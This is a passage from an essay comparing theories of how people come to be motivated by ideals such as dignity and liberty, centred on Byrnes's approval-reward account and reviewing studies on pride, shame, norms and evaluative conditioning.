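The money is attractive, and he starts to imagine taking it. But when he imagines crawling, he sees himself much as the head waiter would, and that thought brings a real punishment signal. When he imagines showing the man out, he thinks of the colleague who walked off her shift and of how the others talked about her, and that thought brings a reward. The customer's opinion hardly matters, because the waiter sees him as unimportant or as an enemy. He refuses. If someone asked him why, he might say he couldn't have lived with himself and not mention the head waiter.

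A simpler explanation is that he was afraid of being found out. Byrnes agrees that some of this fear can persist when discovery is practically impossible. He compares it to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, which doesn't stop immediately when you know the spider can't get out. But he doubts that such fear is the main reason for his own honesty. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. Yet he worries about this even when the other person wouldn't much mind the lie, and he hardly worries about annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be honest and correct, which he takes pride in being.

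It is hard to say whether the waiter values dignity for its own sake. Approval motivates him, but he is not trying to get it. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, and they don't usually try to make the character like them. The waiter's refusal therefore seems to reflect something closer to a terminal value than an instrumental one, though he may want to be a dignified person, which is different from wanting people in general to be treated with dignity.

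That difference could affect what he does. Self-image rewards thoughts in which he appears, so it might lead him to refuse to crawl, and to step in if the customer made the same offer to a dishwasher in front of him. It would give him less motive to care about prisoners in a distant country whom he will never be able to help. If their humiliation moves him, the motive probably comes from sympathy, or from value that the concept of "dignity" has acquired.

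### Two routes to pride in dignity

The waiter learned his pride from people he admired, which Byrnes calls the *person-first* route. Byrnes's example is Bob, a proud wine connoisseur whose best friends and favourite celebrities love wine. When Bob talks knowledgeably about wine, his friends are pleased, and their pleasure rewards him. Later he can get a similar reward by imagining their pleasure.

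On the *desire-first* route, Bob starts out loving the taste. Byrnes suggests two ways in which this could turn into pride:

- Bob sees somebody being enthusiastic about wine and finds it exciting, and the excitement blends into admiration for that person. Bob now has someone to admire who would admire him for knowing about wine.
- His own delight in wine leaks into his sense of how others see him, so that he half feels they must be delighted too. Byrnes knows an eight-year-old who begs people to watch him beat a video game and is overjoyed when they do, even though they tell him they don't care.

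Byrnes once attributed this leak to a false belief that other people share one's tastes. He now leans towards some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which could continue even after the person realizes that others' tastes differ, but he says he is still unsure of the details.

A desire-first waiter might have hated being ordered about since he was small. The story of the colleague who walked out would have thrilled him, and he would have admired her whatever the head waiter thought. Byrnes describes the two routes as ends of a spectrum, and most people who care about dignity probably came to do so through some of both.

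One weakness of the person-first route is that it rewards whatever wins approval, and looking dignified often wins as much approval as being dignified. Byrnes thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because it has more effect on how people react in the next few seconds. This is partly why he prefers the desire-first route for machines. In people, a purely person-first ideal would probably change more readily when someone finds new people to admire.

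Such changes are not always accidental. Disapproval hurts only if you pay attention to the person and see them as an important friend, which gives people a reason to stop doing either. Byrnes notes that someone whose friends look down on his interests may stop talking to them about those interests, or drift away and find friends who share them. A person whose friends laugh at his talk of dignity could therefore give up those friends rather than the ideal.

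### When an ideal governs speech more than conduct

Self-image influences what people say about their values more than what they do. Byrnes explains why in *Valence & Normativity* with the example of a smoker who says he is going to quit. At that moment, he is evaluating the act of saying so. Speaking involves thinking about how the listener will take it, so his self-image influences him strongly, while the misery of quitting seems vague and distant. When he later considers lighting a cigarette, the taste and the craving are immediate and his self-image may barely come to mind, though he can be completely sincere on both occasions.

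In the weighted sum, how people look to others has a high weight when they speak, but something else often does when they act. The waiter gives up nothing by telling a friend over a drink that no amount of money could make him crawl. But when the rent is overdue and the cash is on the table, his self-image might have too little weight to decide what he does.

Byrnes defines a person's values as, more or less, whatever that person says they are. He thinks it is normal for someone to value being a good friend and still be a bad one. The value will still make such a person feel guilty, deny having been a bad friend, avoid thinking about it or come up with an excuse. Byrnes would say that the person doesn't really hold the value only if none of these things happened.

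An ideal can therefore matter more to someone than to a person who merely knows about it, yet change little of what he does. If the waiter takes the money and lies awake afterwards, dignity matters to him in a way that it doesn't to a man who takes the money and sleeps well. Their answers to a survey about values might reveal this difference, but would be a poor guide to which of them would crawl.

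### How people come to punish for an ideal

People also punish others for violating their ideals, which Approval Reward seems to explain easily. If the head waiter admires dignity, a young waiter who sneers at a colleague for grovelling shows that he admires it too, and can expect the head waiter's approval.

A reader of Byrnes's work objected that this explanation assumes what it should explain. Sneering at a groveller shows respect for dignity only if people already know that people who care about something punish those who violate it. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, nobody would expect approval for starting, so Approval Reward could sustain enforcement but not start it. The reader granted that sympathy for victims might start it where a violation does harm, but people also punish harmless violations, such as dressing badly.

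Byrnes's answer has two steps. In the first, people clash for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Because Beth is making Alice's evening worse, Alice's brain starts to treat her more like an enemy, and Alice gets angry and may punish her. In the second step, everybody notices that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and begins to treat anger as a sign of what someone cares about. Carol admires Doris, who loves honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar, Doris will infer that Carol loves honesty too, so Carol looks forward to Doris's approval.

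The reader found this plausible as long as Byrnes can explain how a person comes to count as an enemy, which he concedes he has not worked out in detail. If that explanation holds up, it would also help account for the urge to punish free riders, which Tooby and colleagues treat as innate. People could learn that urge from ordinary conflicts over who gets what, without an innate concept of a free rider.

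### Pride as an estimate of what others will think

A group of evolutionary psychologists centred on the University of California, Santa Barbara, agrees with Byrnes that pride is closely tied to approval but explains the tie differently. In their view, our ancestors depended on other people's help to survive illness, injury and hunger, so it helped to know how much an act would raise or lower their value to the group. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* calls anticipated pride a "social pricing signal". A hunter deciding whether to go after a difficult animal adds the respect he would gain to the value of the meat, and he feels that expected respect as pride. The shame he feels when considering an act similarly reflects how much less others would value him for it.

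If this is right, people should feel most proud of whatever their neighbours value most. *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures* (Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues, 2016) first tested the equivalent claim about shame. The researchers wrote short descriptions of discreditable acts and traits, such as being ungenerous or having poor table manners. One group rated how negatively they would view such a person, and another group rated how much shame they would feel in that position. The researchers then averaged each group's ratings for each description and calculated how closely the two sets of averages matched.

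Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017) did the same for pride in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, using descriptions such as "You are trustworthy". Both studies relied on people in large modern societies, who share a good deal of media, so the group then studied small farming, fishing, herding and foraging communities. They examined pride first, in Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), *Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, and then shame, in Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues (2018), *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame*.

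| Study | Sample | Descriptions | Mean correlation with local ratings | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame, 2016 | United States, India and Israel | 29 (24 in Israel) | 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Pride, 2017 | 1,348 people in 16 countries | 25 | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.90 |
| Pride, small communities | 567 people in 10 communities | 10 | 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.92 |
| Shame, small communities | 899 people in 15 communities | 12 | 0.84 | 0.69 to 0.94 |

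Most of these correlations are high, since 1 would be a perfect match. Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020) repeated the original pride and shame studies in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, and both replications met the success criteria they had registered in advance. *The Shame System Operates With High Precision* reports that in the United States and India the match holds even among acts that people consider about equally disgraceful.

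The results are weakest for pride in small communities. The match between pride and local opinion was not statistically significant in four of the ten communities (Tuva in Russia, rural China and both Japanese samples), though ten descriptions give a test little power. Agreement between communities was weaker still. In the 16 countries, pride correlated at 0.75 on average with ratings by people in the other countries, but across the small communities the average was only 0.29, and some pairs of communities had strongly negative correlations. The claim that people everywhere are proud of roughly the same things therefore has much less support than the claim that pride matches local opinion.

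The evidence that pride is special is also weaker than the group suggests. In a follow-up to the 16-country study, happiness matched the audience's ratings almost as well as pride did. The correlations were 0.76 for happiness and 0.77 for pride in India, and 0.72 and 0.81 in the United States. Yet the later paper on small communities lists happiness among the emotions that "failed to track audience valuation". Pride still predicted the ratings in both countries after the researchers controlled for happiness, amusement and excitement, but happiness also predicted them in India.

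The people who rated their own pride came from the same communities as the people who rated others, so the main finding may simply reflect people's pride in what they themselves value, not their estimates of anyone else's opinion. This would fit the older theory that shame is about how people see themselves, which Sznycer and colleagues set out to challenge. Community averages also can't show whether people care more about the opinions of those they admire, as Byrnes's theory requires.

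The two theories disagree most clearly about the waiter. According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, people weight anticipated shame by the odds of being discovered. Behind closed blinds those odds are close to zero, so the waiter should feel almost no shame, and he should crawl and take the money. On Byrnes's view, he can punish himself just by picturing the head waiter. The Santa Barbara group has a possible reply, because it says that people may feel pride without an audience while they are planning what to do, and it could add that our ancestors were rarely sure of keeping a secret. These studies did not vary whether anyone would find out, so we cannot use them to choose between the two views.

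Studying people who move to a new community would be another way to compare the two accounts. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology expects a healthy pride system to adjust with experience to what the new neighbours value. Byrnes would expect this only if the newcomer comes to care more about those neighbours than about the people whose approval he still imagines.

The descriptions contain little about abstract ideals. One of the closest to dignity, from the study of small communities, is "You can defend yourself, so people never push you around". The researchers deliberately kept their wording general because specific standards vary. They mention that an 18th-century European aristocrat could be disgraced by failing to challenge a man who had insulted him in public. People may agree almost everywhere that cowardice is shameful, but that agreement doesn't determine whether dignity requires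 a duel.

They also disagree with some other researchers about what pride is for. The Santa Barbara theory covers both the respect people earn by being useful and the deference they get by being dangerous. But in the 16-country study, a description of knocking out an opponent in front of everybody drew unusually low ratings in several countries. Tracy and Witkower (2026) conclude in their review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, that the posture and expression of pride reliably communicate earned respect but not dominance. This fits Byrnes's view somewhat better, since he attributes the desire to be feared to a separate drive.

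### Skinner on credit, and Chomsky's reply

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner gave a more deflationary account in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). He treated a person's dignity as the credit other people give him, and noticed that they give less when they can easily see why he acted. A lecturer who glances secretly at his notes gets more credit than one who openly reads them out. Similarly, people would admire the waiter for refusing two months' wages to crawl in an empty restaurant, because they can't see what made him refuse, but they would hardly admire him if his boss had been standing there.

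Skinner thought that the person's genes and history of reward and punishment had still made him do it. As science uncovers such causes, we have less to give people credit for. Skinner believed that much of the resistance to a science of behaviour came from people defending that credit, and he wanted them to give it up so that they could design a better culture.

Byrnes also traces the refusal to a history of social reward, but he doesn't conclude that dignity is an illusion or that anyone should stop caring about it. Skinner's definition also leaves out some of what people mean by the word. Many would say that a slave has as much dignity as a king, whatever credit either receives.

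Noam Chomsky attacked the book in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner* (1971), arguing that Skinner's claims are plainly false if words like "reinforcement" are meant in their strict laboratory sense, and only a poor substitute for ordinary talk about what people want and like if the words are meant loosely. He had made a similar complaint in his 1959 review of Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, objecting that Skinner counted things as reinforcing even when they didn't exist and the person had only imagined or hoped for them.

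That complaint also applies to imagined approval. We can explain the waiter's refusal by saying that he imagined the head waiter's admiration, but if he had crawled, we could just as easily say that he imagined what his landlord would think if he couldn't pay the rent. Byrnes has a better defence than Skinner did, because he identifies the reward as a signal from particular circuits, which should be weaker when the imagined person seems unimportant and should change sign when that person seems to be an enemy. In principle, someone could measure this signal and find that he is wrong. Until someone measures it, it is too easy to supply an imaginary audience for any decision after the fact.

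## Other theories of how ideals come to motivate

Byrnes thinks ideals get much of their motivational force from an innate reward for approval. Other theories of how people acquire their culture's values leave this reward out or give it a much smaller role. One way to compare these theories is to imagine a girl called Nell who lacks the reward. She has all the other usual drives, including hunger, pain, curiosity and sympathy, but other people's opinions of her have no innate power to please or hurt her. She grows up in a town that reveres liberty, and every year at school she hears the story of the town's hero, a printer who went to prison for publishing banned pamphlets. Would she ever give anything up for liberty?

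If Byrnes is right, Nell will know the story as well as any of her classmates, but liberty will do little to motivate her unless it gets value from some other drive, such as sympathy for the printer. Under most of the other theories, she is more likely to come to care about liberty, though for different reasons.

### Learning to want what others pursue

In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) draw on psychology and history to ask how people acquire new *ends*, or terminal values. They model a decision as a tree of possible actions and outcomes. A person's *transition function* holds beliefs about what leads to what, such as a 0.9 chance of getting chocolate by opening the fridge. The *reward function* gives each outcome a number, such as 10 for the chocolate and 0 for being in the kitchen. Unlike Byrnes, they put learned ends in the reward function alongside innate ones.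 In their terms, liberty becomes an end for Nell when its number rises above 0.

Rigoli and Lennon think a person can come to value an ideal such as liberty in three ways. Liberty may repeatedly precede something innately good in her own life and so gain value through *conditioned reinforcement*. She may see or hear about this happening to someone else. Or she may work out that another person is pursuing liberty and start wanting it too, which Rigoli and Lennon call *imitative incentive learning*.

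An experiment with rats supports their claim that a learned end can be valued for its own sake. Researchers showed rats a visual cue before giving them sugar water, then made the sugar water repellent by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to get the cue alone. They can hardly have wanted it for the sake of a drink that now repelled them. Likewise, liberty could keep attracting Nell after whatever first made it attractive had lost its appeal.

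The evidence for imitation is harder to interpret. In one study, children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they did a task correctly, but the discs did not affect their performance. After watching other children receive discs, they performed better when they could earn discs themselves. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that the children inferred that the others wanted the discs and came to want them too. But the children may instead have decided that a disc meant an adult was pleased, in which case they were motivated by approval.

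Rigoli and Lennon also explain the desire for liberty historically. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, which gave the surviving peasants much more bargaining power over their landlords. According to historians they cite, the peasants then came to desire freedom and autonomy, as their frequent revolts over the following decades showed. This explanation doesn't require social approval, because freedom had begun to bring other benefits. However, the peasants may have wanted freedom for centuries and revolted once they had a chance of getting it. In that case, the plague would have changed their transition function but not their ends.

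The printer's story shows a gap in the theory. Nell should come to dislike liberty if she learns from what happened to him, since it put him in prison, but she should come to love it if she imitates what he wanted, since she can see from his willingness to go to prison how much he wanted it. Rigoli and Lennon say that people prefer to imitate those who are similar to them or have high status, but they give no rule for which kind of learning wins when the two conflict. They also concede that nobody knows when copying a prestigious person leads someone to want a thing for its own sake. Someone who copies a celebrity's haircut may like it himself, or may only hope that others will like him for it.

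On this theory, Nell could come to value liberty even if approval did not reward her, because approval is only one of many sources of value. She might value liberty because she enjoys reading whatever she likes, or because people she identifies with plainly want it.

### Believing that liberty is good

Peter Carruthers thinks an ideal may come to motivate Nell simply because she believes her teachers. In *A Domain-General Adaptation for Tribal Value-Acquisition*, he argues that believing something to be good or bad gives it some value even before the believer has any experience of it. Ordinary reward learning can then raise or lower that value. Similarly, a child who believes that an act is forbidden also believes that it would be bad to do it, and so begins to find it unattractive. Other people's approval strengthens the value later but doesn't create it.

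He explains this as an adaptation to tribal life. Our ancestors lived in tribes of about 1,000 adults who largely shared their tastes and norms, and anyone who stood out risked ridicule or exclusion. People who could take on the tribe's values quickly, without having to learn them through rewards and punishments, would have had an advantage.

Some of his evidence concerns simple pleasures. Clean air smells unpleasant to people who expect body odour, and wine tastes better to people who believe it was expensive. Another result is closer to the case of liberty. Researchers told children about two imaginary groups: "Squarefaces are good, Thinfaces are bad". The children then showed matching attitudes on a test of automatic associations, but pairing the groups with pleasant and unpleasant things had no such effect. In another study, one short story about an unfamiliar group gave people an attitude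 that survived many rounds of contrary pairings.

These findings fit poorly with Byrnes's view that hearsay has only a weak effect on value. He could reply that the children had heard the word "good" alongside pleasant things thousands of times, so plenty of value could transfer from the word to the Squarefaces. That would explain why the sentence made the children value the Squarefaces, but not why the direct pairings failed to.

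Carruthers also relies on a finding about choice. Researchers told people that they would make a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, but the screen showed only two brief flashes. The researchers then told each person which destination they had preferred, and people went on to rate that destination more highly. Carruthers suggests that people inferred from their supposed choice that, for example, Paris was better than London, and that this belief made them value Paris more. He acknowledges that nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, a lawyer who defended an unpopular speaker only because her boss assigned her the case might come to value free speech because she believed she had chosen it.

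None of these experiments shows that a belief can create a value strong enough to make someone give up a job. Many people sincerely believe that exercise is good but feel no desire to exercise. Carruthers claims only that beliefs produce "some degree" of value, and he describes his argument as speculative.

The lawyer's well-informed colleague is harder to explain. Carruthers could say that the colleague doesn't really believe free speech is good and knows only that other people think so. That reply works only if Carruthers can identify the belief without checking whether it motivates the person. Otherwise, no amount of indifference among well-informed people could count against the theory.

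Nell should therefore feel some pull towards liberty as soon as she accepts that it is good. Since nobody will reward her with approval for acting on it, the pull will probably stay weak unless liberty benefits her in other ways.

### An innate system for norms

Carruthers suspects that a single mechanism handles wine, pain and morality. Sripada and Stich (2012, first published 2006), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, argue instead for innate machinery specialised for norms. They define a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do, whether or not a law or institution backs it. One mechanism detects signs of a norm in the local community and infers what it requires. It passes the norm to a second mechanism, which stores it in a database, detects violations, and motivates the person to comply and to punish violators.

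Genes need not specify any of the norms. Sripada and Stich doubt that any norm is innate, because even the ban on incest has had exceptions, such as marriages between brothers and sisters in Roman Egypt. Under the proposal, a rule motivates people because of where the mind stores it, regardless of its content. This would explain how genes could make people care about ideas that genes cannot describe.

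A child must somehow recognise which of the things she learns are norms, but Sripada and Stich leave open how. Children acquire some norms before they see anyone punished for breaking them, so punishment can't be the only cue. Sad faces don't seem to be necessary or sufficient for recognising a norm. Explicit instruction may help, but a child can't understand it until she has learned a language. Byrnes faces a similar difficulty in explaining how an innate circuit could detect an insult.

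Sripada and Stich's best evidence comes from experiments with money. In a game run by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played in anonymous groups of four. Each player received 20 units and could keep them or invest them in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If everyone invested everything, each player ended up with 32. A player who kept everything while the others invested everything got 44. Players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 units from someone else. The groups changed after every round, so punishers could not benefit if the people they punished invested more later. Even so, 84.3% of the players punished somebody at least once in six rounds, and 34.3% did so five times or more.

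Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who rejects the innate norm system, doubts that such games show how people normally behave. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), she cites studies in more natural settings in which people rarely paid to punish an offence against someone else when nobody was watching. Players in a laboratory may want to impress the experimenter, who is always watching. She accepts that people are intrinsically motivated to punish, but disputes that this requires a special mechanism, because laboratory mice and hamsters will also work for a chance to fight.

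It is also unclear where the norm system would get its motivating force. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, considers four possibilities. The system may draw on basic emotions such as anger and disgust, on a wider set of motives that includes the urge to imitate, or on general good and bad feeling, or it may have its own distinct motive. Kelly takes the last possibility seriously but says that nobody has yet made a convincing case for it. If the force comes from elsewhere, approval could be one source, and the norm system would then be compatible with Byrnes's theory.

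Kelly also describes people much like the lawyer's colleague. A scholar may know every norm of ancient Sparta without feeling any urge to obey them, and a driver may keep to 55 miles an hour only until she knows there are no police on the road. Kelly says that neither has *internalised* the rule, because it has not entered the norm system. This clearly describes how the colleague differs from the lawyer, but it doesn't explain why free speech entered her norm system and not his, since they grew up with much the same rules.

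Sripada and Stich suspect that the mind keeps "two sets of books", storing explicit moral beliefs separately from norms. This could be one reason why people might hold a moral belief that barely affects them. Someone might be persuaded by a good argument that offensive speech deserves protection and still react to an offensive speaker as before. They admit there is little evidence for this idea.

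An ideal such as liberty also differs from a norm in that it can inspire people to do more than rules require. The norm "Do not stop people from speaking" could go in the database, but it doesn't require anyone to start a newspaper or go to prison for one. If the norm system provides its own motivation, Nell will obey her town's rules about liberty even when she is alone, and she will be angry with people who break them. It is much less certain that she will admire the printer enough to follow him.

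### Approval as ordinary reinforcement

Heyes argues that people could acquire norms through kinds of learning they share with other animals. She agrees with Sripada and Stich that norms exist in every society, matter a great deal, appear early in childhood and motivate people intrinsically, but she denies that these facts show the machinery behind norms is innate. Reading also matters a great deal, yet it is too recent for an innate mechanism for it to have evolved. And norms may exist in every society because societies facing similar problems of cooperation arrived at similar solutions.

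Heyes illustrates her alternative with Victorian children who stood up whenever an adult entered the room. At first a child stands because adults smile at her when she does. The feeling of rising from her chair comes just before the smiles so often that it becomes rewarding in that setting, and she enjoys standing up even if nobody smiles. Heyes says this kind of conditioned reinforcement "amounts to intrinsic motivation". Byrnes thinks liberty acquires its value in much the same way, but he starts from a specific innate reward for approval, whereas Heyes allows only that evolution made people more sensitive to social rewards in general.

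For abstract rules about ideals such as liberty, which have no bodily sensation of their own, Heyes relies on a slower, conscious way of thinking about what people ought to do. She believes children build this way of thinking from other people's comments and arguments, and she calls such a culturally inherited skill a *cognitive gadget*. In her view, people even learn from others to feel the guilt and indignation that lead them to uphold norms.

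This part of Heyes's theory gives a rather limited account of motivation. Birch (2023) challenged her on the role of feeling in *Affect is at the heart of norm psychology*, and she agreed that she had neglected it. Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept many of her criticisms of innate norm systems but think her account is too minimal.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval a more central role. It defines a norm minimally, as a regularity in behaviour, and treats approval and disapproval as rewards and punishments that pass norms on. It defends this partly on the grounds that learning from other people's reactions can be safer and faster than learning from consequences. A child can learn about poisonous mushrooms from a scolding instead of being poisoned, and a farmer can learn from a neighbour's frown that his technique is bad without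 waiting for the harvest.

The same reasoning explains how approval can sustain a practice whose effects are hard to judge. Some farmers in Kalimantan, in Borneo, decide where to sow by watching how birds behave. A bad harvest doesn't refute the method, because someone may have performed the ritual incorrectly, but farmers who follow it immediately win their neighbours' approval. The benefits of free speech are also slow and hard to trace, so approval might sustain it in a similar way.

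This theory matters most for Nell because it explains why people care about approval at all. A pleased parent tends to bring food, warmth and affection, while an angry one tends to be loud and unpleasant. A baby with no innate interest in approval could learn this pattern and come to value approval for its own sake. Nell could then learn to value liberty from her teachers, just as her classmates do.

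The learning rule that gave liberty a value of 0.88 for the lawyer after 20 pairings with approval shows how well learned approval might work. Suppose Nell has learned to value approval from its pairing with comfort worth 1. After 10 pairings at the same learning rate, approval is worth about 0.65 to her. Twenty pairings of liberty with approval would then bring liberty to 0.57, just under the 0.6 the lawyer needed to take her case. But after 50 pairings with comfort, approval would be worth 0.99, and the same 20 pairings would bring liberty to 0.87. Most children have had far more than 50 such experiences, so in an ordinary family a learned taste for approval would look almost exactly like an innate one.

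A learned taste for approval might not last, though. An adult no longer depends on people who approve of her for meals and cuddles, so a value that came from those things could fade. Other benefits of approval, such as jobs and friends, may keep it going. If they don't, Nell should gradually lose interest in what people think of her as she gets older.

### The cost of defying expectations

Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett agree that the desire for a good reputation explains some conformity, but they think people can also feel obliged to do things that would not improve their reputation. In *The sense of should* (2021), they derive this feeling from three assumptions about the brain: it constantly predicts what will happen, it uses extra energy when its predictions fail, and it tries in advance to avoid using that energy. Other people are among the hardest things to predict,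 but they become easier if you do what they expect, because they then react in familiar ways. The feeling that you *should* do something is, roughly, the discomfort of anticipating what will happen if you violate their expectations.

This would explain why people find it so uncomfortable to break a pointless rule. Someone who stands facing the other passengers in a lift harms nobody and may never see them again, but he can't tell what they will do next.

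Some of the studies Heyes reviews fit this theory well. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group listened to one kind of music. The children then disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that it was "not allowed". Adults also confuse what is common with what is good. When they learned about an imaginary hunting tool, their idea of its normal length depended on both which lengths they had seen most often and which worked best. If people had an innate system just for norms, frequency alone should not influence their judgements of right and wrong so easily. Heyes herself uses the discomfort of surprise to explain why people are unfriendly to those who behave strangely.

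The theory has more difficulty explaining the people who do most for liberty. By publishing a banned pamphlet, the printer defied the expectations of those around him and made their behaviour much harder to predict. Theriault, Young and Barrett could reply that he was living up to the expectations of fellow dissidents, or of readers he had only imagined. But they would then need to explain why those expectations mattered more to him than those of the police. Byrnes's theory offers an answer, which is that people give more weight to the opinions of those who seem important and friendly to them.

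Pleasant surprises are another difficulty for this theory. An unexpected compliment is a failed prediction, yet most people enjoy it. Some surprises may be worthwhile despite the failed prediction, but something other than predictability has to make them worthwhile. Kelly remarks that researchers have only begun to apply this general approach to norms.

Nell can feel this kind of pressure without finding approval rewarding. In her town, where everyone expects people to respect free speech, she will feel that she should respect it too. If her family moves to a town where people expect censorship, she will feel increasing pressure to join in as she learns what her new neighbours expect. She would be following whatever the people around her expected, and liberty itself would have no particular value for her.

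### Doing what someone like me would do

Joel Leibo and colleagues go further and question whether explanations of social behaviour have to start from reward. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they propose that people often choose by *pattern completion*, much as a language model continues a text. A person's brain takes in the situation, her memories and her sense of who she is, and fills in what comes next. In effect, she answers the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A community's habits of praising and sanctioning behaviour determine which patterns count as appropriate there, and people learn those patterns largely through experience.

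The theory explains well how behavior changes with context. A lawyer may swear among friends, speak formally in court and avoid politics at her parents' dinner table, usually without weighing any rewards. Language models make the theory more plausible, because they pick up a great many social conventions by learning to predict text. But they are imperfect evidence, because companies usually train them further on people's ratings of their answers, which resemble social approval.

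Pattern completion also suggests a different account of why the lawyer's colleague turns the case down. He can easily continue the story of a passionate defender of free speech, but he doesn't see himself as that sort of person, so he doesn't continue his own story that way. The theory then has to explain how he and the lawyer came to see themselves so differently. If people identify with those they admire, that explanation may need something like Byrnes's account of self-image.

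Choices that require sacrifice are the hardest to explain this way, because someone can see how a pattern continues without wanting to act on it. The printer knew that most people in his position would keep quiet, and he presumably had months to think about prison. Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to, and that no society is honest simply because its members have never thought of lying. If so, Nell can learn from a pattern what brave people do, but she will still have to choose whether to do it.

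Under Leibo's theory, Nell might therefore defend liberty regularly because people from her town do, without finding it attractive. The other theories make this unlikely. Her neighbours might never guess from her behaviour that liberty doesn't attract her.

### How to tell the theories apart

| Theory | What could move Nell | What she would do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval Reward | Other innate drives, such as sympathy | Know the ideal well but rarely sacrifice anything for it |
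| Cultural incentive learning | Benefits that come with liberty, or other people's pursuit of it | Possibly come to want liberty for its own sake |
| Value from belief | Believing that liberty is good | Feel a weak pull at once |
| Innate norm system, with its own motive | Having learned the town's rules | Obey and enforce them, even alone |
| Social reinforcement | Approval, once she has learned to value it | Behave much like her classmates |
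| Expectations | The discomfort of surprising people | Respect liberty here and censorship elsewhere |
| Pattern completion | Her idea of what people like her do | Act for liberty, perhaps without wanting it |

Several of these theories could be true together, and *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* argues for such a mixture. If ideals motivate people through more than one mechanism, an experiment will rarely refute a whole theory, but it can show how much each mechanism contributes.

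The most direct way to test Carruthers's theory against Byrnes's is to introduce people to an unfamiliar ideal. Researchers could give one group good reasons to think it worthwhile, without any sign of approval. Another group would receive approval whenever they mentioned the ideal but hear nothing about its merits. Both groups could then give up money for it in private. If Carruthers is right, the first group should pay something immediately. Byrnes would expect the second group to pay more than the first, and to pay still more after further pairings of the ideal with approval.

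Researchers could test imitation by letting people watch someone work hard for the ideal while everyone around him ignores it. Rigoli and Lennon would expect some observers to start wanting the ideal. If observers adopt the ideal only when the person receives approval or they already admire him, that would favour Byrnes's account.

Researchers could test the expectation theory by separating what is common from what people admire. The two go together in most communities, but in Nell's town almost everyone admires the printer and almost nobody behaves as he did. Someone motivated by approval should be drawn to his example, whereas someone who mainly wants to avoid surprising people should act as most others do. A town where everyone evades taxes and everyone disapproves of it would provide the reverse comparison. Pattern completion could fit either result, depending on whom people identify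 with, so researchers would have to measure identification beforehand.

Heyes proposes a test for innate norm systems that doesn't depend on whether a motive is intrinsic. Researchers would record what children see and hear about norms and look for abilities that appear before the children could have learned them. If children enforce a new rule without having had a chance to learn about enforcement, that supports Sripada and Stich, but if the ability closely follows what adults say and do, that supports Heyes.

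Finding out whether the desire for approval is itself innate is much harder. It would require children whose carers' moods had little connection with food, warmth or comfort, and such children usually suffer from many other kinds of neglect. Deliberately raising a child that way would be unethical, and nobody knows how to remove a single social drive from a human brain. An engineer can, however, build an artificial learner without a reward for approval, surround it with others that pursue and praise an ideal, and see whether it ever accepts a loss for that ideal when none of them can observe it.

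## Experiments and field studies on approval and ideals in people

Psychologists tested parts of the approval account on people long before Byrnes proposed it. The most basic part is that an idea becomes more attractive when it is repeatedly paired with something good. Researchers study this through *evaluative conditioning*, in which they repeatedly pair something neutral with something pleasant or unpleasant, then ask people how they feel about the neutral thing. If such pairing had no effect, it would be hard to see how a teacher's smiles could make anyone value liberty.

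### Pairing a name with pleasant words

In *Attitudes Established by Classical Conditioning* (1958), Staats and Staats told students in Arizona that they would be learning two lists of words at once. Names of nationalities appeared on a screen, 18 times each. About a second after each name appeared, the experimenter said a word and the students repeated it aloud. For half of the students, "Dutch" always came with a pleasant word, such as "gift" or "happy", and "Swedish" with an unpleasant one, such as "bitter" or "failure"; for the other half, this was reversed. The experimenter never used the same word twice, so the students could pick up only the general pleasantness of the words paired with a name. They then rated each name from 1 (pleasant) to 7 (unpleasant).

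The two nationalities had average ratings of about 2.3 when paired with pleasant words and 3.0 when paired with unpleasant ones. In a second experiment, with the names Tom and Bill, the gap was wider, at 2.3 against 3.8. The first result is less reliable than it looks. It comes from only 24 students, and "Dutch" averaged 2.67 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, so the whole difference came from "Swedish". One group also gave more favourable ratings overall than the other, which Staats and Staats could not explain.

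They thought the same process was at work in ordinary speech, so that the sentence "Dutch people are honest" transfers some of the good feeling attached to "honest" to the Dutch. On that view, a teacher who says that liberty is precious would be doing something similar. They also cite Razran's experiments from the 1930s, which used political slogans, and slogans are closer to ideals than first names are. Razran changed people's ratings of the slogans by presenting them during a free lunch or along with a bad smell.

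The Arizona experiment concerns how value passes from one thought to the next, not how approval creates value. Nobody praised the students, and the pleasant words had only the value that the students had already learned to give them. The students also gave their ratings immediately, to the experimenter, and sacrificed nothing by doing so. The experiment therefore did not test whether a liking persists without an audience, lasts after the pleasant words stop, or is strong enough for people to make a sacrifice for it.

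### Students who guessed the purpose

Staats and Staats left out 17 students who said they had noticed the pattern. Page (1969), in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment*, suspected that many more had noticed it and were simply giving the experimenter what he seemed to want. In an earlier interview, one woman had told him she didn't really dislike the name Bill, her husband's name, but had marked it as bad for the purposes of the experiment.

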